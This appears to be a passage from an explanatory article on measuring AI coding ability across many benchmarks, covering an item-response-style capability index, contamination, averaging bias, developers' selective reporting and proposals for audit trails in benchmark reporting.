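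Evaluators can make the comparison more informative by choosing a new benchmark with similar languages, patch sizes and grading. They can also compare A with several other models. If A's score drops much more than all of theirs, a peculiarity of one comparison model cannot be the reason.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Comparing models two at a time becomes impractical with dozens of benchmarks, and few models have attempted them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to place both models and benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who took different exams. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

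score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. If the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The function σ keeps the score between 0% and 100%, so when a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, further improvement raises its score very little.

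A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The program can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at 140 to 59% for a model at 150. On ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models in this range better but saturates sooner.

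Ho and colleagues tested whether the capability values could predict results from outside the index, using METR's time horizons, which measure a model by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. The capability values predicted the time horizons with an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. Single benchmarks with enough data had a median *R*² of 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified had a negative one, meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Each fit covers only a modest number of models, but the result supports combining benchmarks.

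### What a score above the prediction means

In an invented example, an issue-repair benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and a model has an index value of 150. The model's expected score is σ(0.1 × 5), or about 62%. If it actually scores 80%, it matches the expected score of a model with an index value of about 159.

A gap of 18 points would show that the model does much better on this benchmark than its other results suggest, but not why. The model may have memorized answers or looked them up, its developer may have tuned it to the benchmark, or it may have run in an unusually good scaffold. It may also be better at programming than at other tasks.

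Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above the prediction on Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below it. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They read these gaps as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on image tasks. That interpretation is reasonable, but contamination could still account for part of the Verified gap. An inflated score also slightly raises a model's estimated capability, which makes its other scores look too low by comparison.

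Other coding benchmarks can help separate skill from exposure to the test. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes an index that uses only software-engineering benchmarks but keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index. A model with a software index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at software than at other tasks. Skill is the more likely explanation if a model beats its predicted scores on many coding benchmarks, but leakage or tuning becomes more likely if it does so only on Verified. An evaluator would have to leave Verified out of the software index for this test, because an inflated Verified score would also raise the prediction.

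A benchmark can be contaminated even when scores on it are close to the predictions. If contamination raised every model's score, the fitting program would estimate the benchmark to be easier than it is, and its predictions would match the inflated scores. The method can reveal only contamination that affects some models more than others.

### Why averaging can preserve a bias

Averaging several benchmarks reduces random errors but not an error they all share. Suppose three benchmarks draw on the same repositories, and familiarity with those projects raises a model's score by 6 points on each. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the random errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 2 / √3, or about 1.2 points, but it is still 6 points too high. Adding more benchmarks from those repositories would make the average look more precise without making it more accurate.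 If familiarity raised only one of the three scores, the average would be 2 points too high.

Many coding benchmarks take tasks from the same repositories. Even the live benchmarks SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench include tasks from some of the repositories used in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

Benchmarks from different repositories can still share a method. Verified and SWE-Bench Pro have similar faults because, as OpenAI notes, both reuse tests from developers' pull requests. Most issue-repair benchmarks also grade patches only by running tests, so averaging their scores would not reveal the untidy code that the maintainers in METR's study rejected.

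Combined indices have a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its weight in their model without adding new evidence. Entering several overlapping sets of GitHub issues has much the same effect.

Benchmarks can agree on how models rank even when their scores are inflated. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of a general ability that helps with many tasks. Such an ability is probably the main reason for the agreement, since the correlation is high even between benchmarks in different categories. But inflation that raises all models' scores equally would not change these correlations,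 because the models' order would stay the same.

### What AI developers publish

Leading developers already report several coding scores when they release a model, but often with too little detail to compare them. In one week around the start of September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI released GPT-6 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026) writes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone looking only at the published benchmarks might conclude that Muse Spark was the best of the three at coding and Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts this ranking and complains that such results come with very little information about the scaffold, prompts and tools used to produce them.

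Developers have also begun to report scores on benchmarks that nobody else can inspect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it chose or checked the tasks. A gain of 4.6 points could easily be chance on 100 tasks but would be convincing on 2,000. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 likewise included an internal coding evaluation that compared the model only with its predecessor, and Cursor featured its own CursorBench when it released Composer 2.5.

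### Proposals for better reporting

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets three conditions for treating a score as evidence of ability: the benchmark must match the intended work, the agent must not have been exposed to the solution, and the grading must reject wrong solutions. A single benchmark rarely meets all three, but a developer can combine several with different weaknesses, such as a repaired public benchmark, a live one, one built from private code, and reviews by maintainers. If a model leads on all of these, a single flaw is unlikely to explain its lead.

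Separate scores can reveal a disagreement between benchmarks that alerts a reader to a problem, whereas an average can hide it. In the invented example, models A and B average 65% and 57.5%, which hides their tie on the new benchmark. A single index is more useful for following progress over many years, because individual benchmarks saturate, but less useful for choosing a coding tool. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialized model may receive a low index value despite being very good in its field.

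CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, tests all models on SWE-Bench Pro in the same setup, so that differences in scaffolds do not affect the ranking. On SWE Atlas, the choice of scaffold changed which model led. GPT-5.4 was 1.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 when each ran in its developer's scaffold and 0.9 points behind in mini-swe-agent, though both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The developers' scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code, raised the scores of both models and are what customers usually use. A fixed scaffold is better for comparing models, while the developer's own is closer to what a customer gets. Raghavendra and colleagues report both, which seems the best solution when an evaluator can afford it.

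**An audit trail.** Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Alongside each score, its publisher would report:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- any names or other details that the tests require but the task does not state
- the precautions against leakage
- the remaining uncertainty
- a separate score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

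*Measuring what Matters (2025)*, a study of the validity of AI benchmarks, makes overlapping recommendations, including preparing for contamination, using statistics to compare models and analyzing errors. An audit trail would help even a reader who sees only one score.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, but it would be harder to enforce there unless companies gave independent reviewers access to the tasks. In *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews, Epoch AI's effort to review benchmarks independently. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

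### Objections to using more benchmarks

Every additional benchmark takes money and time. Raghavendra and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE Atlas, with three attempts at each of the 284 tasks, or nearly 12,000 runs. Stewart reports an estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Repeating old tests therefore becomes cheaper, but evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, and reviews by maintainers do not become cheaper in the same way.

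A longer list also gives developers more chances to pick favorable results. Suppose two equally good models attempt ten benchmarks and chance alone decides which one leads on each. About 95% of the time, a given developer's model would lead on at least three, and the developer could publish only those. Naming the benchmarks before running them would prevent this. Epoch AI limits the problem by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable. Some scores in its index still come from developers' reports.

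Changing the set of benchmarks also makes progress harder to follow. OpenAI used Verified for 18 months, then recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only five months. The setup for a single benchmark can change too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for Verified. Scores rose significantly, so it retested important models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

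An index can connect old and new benchmarks if enough models have attempted both, but its values are not fixed. Epoch AI recalculates them all together, so a model's value can change even when nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI also scales its software-engineering index to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so the software-engineering index cannot show whether AI has improved faster at software than at other work.
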